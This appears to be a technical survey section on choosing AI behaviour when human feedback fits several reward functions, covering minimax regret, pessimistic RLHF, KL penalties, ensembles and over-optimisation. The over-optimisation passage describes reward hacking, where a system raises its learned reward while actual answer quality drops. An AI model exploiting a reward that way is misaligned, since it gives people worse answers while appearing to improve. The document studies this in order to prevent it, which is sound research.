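Only one study above, by Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, calculates sharp bounds from a feedback log, and the log's missing ratings were simulated. Lazzati and Metelli formally define the feasible reward set, and Lang and colleagues describe exactly what partial observation leaves undetermined. The experiments on users' aims, hearts and the design of rating tasks reveal problems but don't bound their effects.

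## Choosing behaviour when several rewards fit the feedback

Suppose the support desk's chatbot can handle a billing dispute in three ways. It can settle the dispute at once (A), propose a settlement and ask the customer to confirm it (B), or explain the rules and leave the decision to the customer (C). The designers have a log of comparisons between answers to other requests. In every pair, the quicker answer also left the customer more in control, so the designers cannot tell from the log whether people valued speed or control. A reward function that favours speed fits the log, and so does one that favours control.

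| | A | B | C | A one third of the time, B two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward (speed) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Second reward (control) | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Lowest reward | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Largest regret | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Designers who take the first reward as true choose A. Maximin selects C, which is worth 0.4 under both rewards. Minimax regret selects B, which is at most 0.3 below the best behaviour under either reward. If the chatbot can choose at random, picking A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3 lowers the largest regret to 0.2, the lowest any mixture can achieve.

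Most current methods fit a single reward and then act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli point out that when several rewards fit equally well, the details of the fitting program determine which one it returns.

### Matching the choice to its use

Lazzati and Metelli describe the intended use of the reward by a set of possible outputs and a loss L(r, x), which is the cost of output x if r is the true reward. They then choose the x that minimises

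max over r in R of L(r, x),

where R is the feasible reward set. If x is a policy and the loss is its shortfall from the best policy under r, this rule is minimax regret.

The worst-case loss that remains measures how uninformative the feedback is for a given use. It is 0.2 for choosing the chatbot's behaviour. The same log is much less informative for predicting how much better A is than C. That difference could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6, so the best guess is 0.1, which could be off by as much as 0.5.

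*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* used a stricter test, which feedback passes only if every feasible reward leads to the same output. Suppose one reward gives three actions the values 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 0.9, 1 and 0. The feedback fails the test because the two rewards have different best actions, yet always taking the first action loses at most 0.1. The best mixture takes the first action 91% of the time and the second otherwise, and loses at most 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli wrongly suggest that an even mixture of these two actions would be better than always taking the first, but it loses 0.5 under the first reward.

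Choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret can help a great deal when the feedback is vague. Suppose the feedback shows only that a certain policy is optimal. A reward that scores all behaviour equally fits that feedback, and a system trained on it might do anything, including the worst thing possible. The policy shown to be optimal has no regret under any reward that fits the feedback, so choosing by worst-case regret avoids this risk.

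### A useful reward may not fit the feedback

Often the output has to be a reward function, because a separate program will maximise it. The best reward to supply may lie outside the feasible set. If the set contains only the chatbot's two rewards, a program that maximises either of them will never choose B. To get B, the designers have to supply a third reward, such as an average of the two with 60% of the weight on the second.

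Sometimes even averaging the rewards is not enough to single out a cautious action. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which three actions are worth 1, 0 and 0.5 under one reward and 0, 1 and 0.5 under the other. The third action never loses more than 0.5, but no weighted average of the two rewards makes it the only best action. A reward outside the set that fits the feedback can. Such a reward serves only to steer the training program, so it should not be read as an estimate of what people want or reused for another purpose.

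### What Rob-ReL computes

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much a person prefers one policy to another. It accepts demonstrations from someone whose behaviour is close to optimal, and comparisons between two sequences of actions or two policies. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value between the two policies, m and M, across all rewards that fit the feedback. Its estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which can be wrong by at most (M − m)/2.

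Both searches are convex problems, so a computer can solve them without getting stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best overall. With high probability, the estimate's true error is at most the smallest possible worst-case error plus a chosen ε. The required data and computing time grow polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps. The proof assumes that at least one reward fits every piece of feedback by some margin.

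The experiment is very small, with 12 states on a three-lane road and trips of five steps. A simulated person, Alice, values a ball on the road at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. After six pieces of feedback, her preference for always steering right over always steering left could still be anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82. The true value was 0.39. Choosing an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could have given an error of up to 1.64.

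The algorithm received the exact policies and environment, so the experiment did not test how it handles sampling error. The interval contains zero, so the feedback did not show which policy Alice preferred. If a designer had to choose between only these two policies, the formula for splitting requests would assign 62% of them (1.02/1.64) to the first policy.

### Why a worst-case reward needs a reference

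Another problem with maximin is that its choice can depend on a constant that comparison logs leave undetermined for each prompt. The chatbot's second reward would fit the log just as well with any constant added. The table shows each behaviour's lowest reward after such a change, and the resulting choices if the chatbot cannot mix behaviours.

| Constant added to the second reward | A | B | C | Maximin | Minimax regret |
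|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | C | B |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | B | B |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | A | B |

A meaningless constant can therefore make any of the three behaviours the maximin choice. Maximin compares scores across rewards, which makes sense only if the rewards have the same zero. Regret subtracts the value of the best behaviour under the same reward, so the constant cancels, as it does in the gain over a fixed reference policy.

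Requiring rewards to lie between 0 and 1 does not avoid the problem. If every shift within that range is possible, the worst case for each reward is the shift that gives its least valued behaviour a score of 0. Maximin then selects B, because the range implicitly makes each reward's least valued behaviour the reference.

If the log determined every difference in value between the three behaviours, the constant would not matter, because all feasible rewards would rank them the same way. The argument also applies only to a constant that all the options share. If nobody compared the chatbot's answers with help from a person, the value of that help could vary independently of the value of the answers, and the constant would not cancel from regret.

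### Pessimistic reward estimation

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, brought the lower-confidence-bound idea to comparison logs. They assume that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and estimate the weights θ from the comparisons. Their method keeps all the weights close enough to the estimate θ̂ and picks the policy with the best worst case. A policy's score is

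θ̂ · (φ − v) − f × √[(φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v)],

where φ is the policy's average features and v is a reference vector. The matrix Σ records how much the compared answers differed in each feature, and f shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

The reference vector v accounts for the missing constant. In Zhu and colleagues' example, one answer has features (1, 1) and the other (1, 0), so comparing them gives no information about the weight of the first feature, which they share. The penalty on the first answer can be arbitrarily large when v = 0, but setting v = (1, 0) cancels the shared feature and limits the penalty to f.

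The baseline v can change the pessimistic choice, although Zhu and colleagues say that subtracting it does not change the resulting policy. Their claim is true if the weights are known. Suppose the first answer seems better by 0.2, but this estimate could be off by 0.3 in either direction. The method keeps whichever answer is v, because switching to the first could lose 0.1 and switching to the second could lose 0.5. This method is max-min gain relative to v, and Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common features in the data as v. Minimax regret needs no baseline and would give the first answer 83% of the time.

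The guarantee resembles the one for bandits. The policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the direction from v to the best policy. Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four actions in which optimising the most likely reward leaves an average shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar guarantee for sequences of decisions with rewards that need not be weighted sums.

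The penalty stays large where no comparison is informative, so it protects against missing comparisons as well as small samples. The method assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so the penalty does not protect against raters misjudging what they see.

Two later methods also choose a reference first. Chen and colleagues describe a method by Cen and colleagues that fits the reward while penalising rewards under which the best policy has a high value. Without a reference, the optimisation could shrink this penalty indefinitely by lowering all rewards for a prompt equally, which would not change behaviour. The method therefore subtracts the average reward of a *calibration policy*. With logged data, the penalty pushes the learned policy towards the calibration policy.

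*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several models and sets each one's average reward for logged answers to zero, which makes the behaviour policy the reference. It then takes the lowest reward that any of the models gives an answer.

### Penalties for leaving a reference model

The most common form of caution is to subtract from the reward β times a measure of how far the new system departs from a reference model, usually the system before this stage of training. This measure, the *KL divergence*, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the system's answers. Constants again cancel. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as justifying such penalties, because staying near the reference model keeps the system close to the answers that the data cover.

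Penalising departures from the reference chatbot can hedge between rewards by accident. Suppose the reference chatbot chooses A, B and C equally often, and training uses the first reward with β = 1. The new chatbot then chooses A 44% of the time, B 32% and C 24%, and its largest regret is 0.24, close to the best possible 0.2. But if the reference chose A 90% of the time and the others 5% each, the new chatbot would choose A 93% of the time and its largest regret would be 0.38. The penalty depends on how the reference behaves and is unaffected by which other rewards fit the feedback.

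Jiang and Xie add that the logarithm makes the penalty weak. If the reference gives a certain kind of answer once in a million times, a system that always gives that kind of answer has a divergence of about 14. With β = 0.1 it would lose only 1.4 units of reward, so an error larger than that in the learned reward could make always giving that kind of answer look worthwhile. Jiang and Xie report recent work on language models in which such penalties alone did not stop systems from moving outside the data.

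### Reward-model ensembles

A designer can also train several reward models and penalise answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: their average, their minimum, and the average minus a multiple λ of their variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are related to one formula,

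−β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each model's score. A very large β gives the average and a β close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 1 and two score it −1, for an average of 0.6. With β = 0.2, the exact formula gives −0.68, but the variance rule gives −1.18, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. But the variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

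Each model may also add its own constant to its scores for each prompt. If the chatbot's two rewards form an ensemble and λ is 1, the variance rule selects B. Adding 1 to the second reward changes the choice to A, although it doesn't change either model's preferences. Subtracting each model's average score for a fixed reference policy would prevent this.

An ensemble also samples only part of the feasible set. Models trained on the same log can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Hahami and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that taking an ensemble's minimum can do worse than taking its average when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

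### Regret and over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* occurs when further training raises the learned reward but lowers the quality of the answers. Researchers usually measure quality with a *gold* reward model, a stronger model used in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the gold reward first rose and then fell as a system moved away from its starting point, while the learned reward kept rising.

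Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether regret is a better guide than value. For each prompt, they consider every set of rewards whose total distance from the learned rewards is at most δ. If the learned reward of answer i is rᵢ and the system gives it with probability πᵢ, the largest regret is

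δ + max(rᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢrᵢ.

In the worst case, the whole error δ falls on a single answer that already scores well but that the system seldom gives.

Suppose two answers have learned rewards of 1.0 and 0.7, and δ is 0.6. The first answer's true advantage could then be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.9. Minimising the largest regret gives the first answer 75% of the time, the same share as the formula for splitting requests. Maximising the worst-case value gives each answer half the time, regardless of which one scored higher.

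In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on worst-case regret reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training methods that treat the learned reward as correct. Training on worst-case value reached only 0.79. By this measure, pessimism about value did more harm than the over-optimisation it was meant to prevent. The comparison uses the peak of each run, which a designer without a gold model could not identify, and it does not show how people would judge the answers.

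These results support regret as a criterion, but they do not test partial identification. The designer chooses δ, and the set of rewards allows the same error for an answer raters compared a thousand times as for one they never saw. As δ grows, the best policy approaches a uniform choice among all possible answers, most of which would be nonsense. A set built from the feedback could rule out the rewards that give nonsense high scores.

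### Where worst-case regret can mislead

Wang and colleagues note that minimising worst-case regret is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large problem quickly. Their formula avoids this by treating each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so its training can only approximate the solution. Lazzati and Metelli expect different kinds of feedback and different uses to need different algorithms.

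Adding a constant to a reward doesn't affect regret, but rescaling the reward does. If the chatbot's second reward were ten times as large, the largest regrets would be 4 for A, 1 for B and 0.6 for C, and the choice would change from B to C. The scale depends on an assumption about the noise in people's choices, so a wrong assumption can change the decision.

A single implausible reward can have the same effect. Suppose a third reward also fits the log and gives 0 to A and B and 1.0 to C. B's largest regret rises to 1.0, so minimax regret selects C. If mixing is possible, the best policy chooses C five eighths of the time and A the rest. The designers could multiply each reward's regret by a weight for its plausibility, as *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* suggests. With a weight of 0.1 on the third reward and 1 on the others, minimax regret without mixing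 selects B again, though someone has to justify the weight.

A better remedy is to ask people to compare B with C. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, they would choose C 43% of the time under the first reward, 52% under the second and 73% under the third. About a hundred comparisons would usually distinguish the third reward from the other two, and about a thousand would distinguish the first two from each other.

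Changing the options can also undo a guarantee. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a limit on regret for one set of policies does not generally hold for another. If the chatbot had a fourth behaviour worth 0.2 under the first reward and 1.0 under the second, B's largest regret would rise from 0.3 to 0.7. Designers who expect the options to change may do better to focus on learning the reward itself.

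The most serious failure occurs when the feasible set omits the true reward. If the designers had considered only the first two rewards and the third were true, their mixture of A and B would lose 1.0, although its stated maximum loss was 0.2. Stronger assumptions about how people gave feedback shrink the set and reduce the stated loss, which makes this failure harder to notice. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a driver demonstrating safe driving. Assuming that the driver is optimal gives a smaller set than assuming that the driver is nearly optimal, but the smaller set may exclude the true reward. A designer can calculate the worst loss under both assumptions to see how much of the apparent safety comes from the stronger one.
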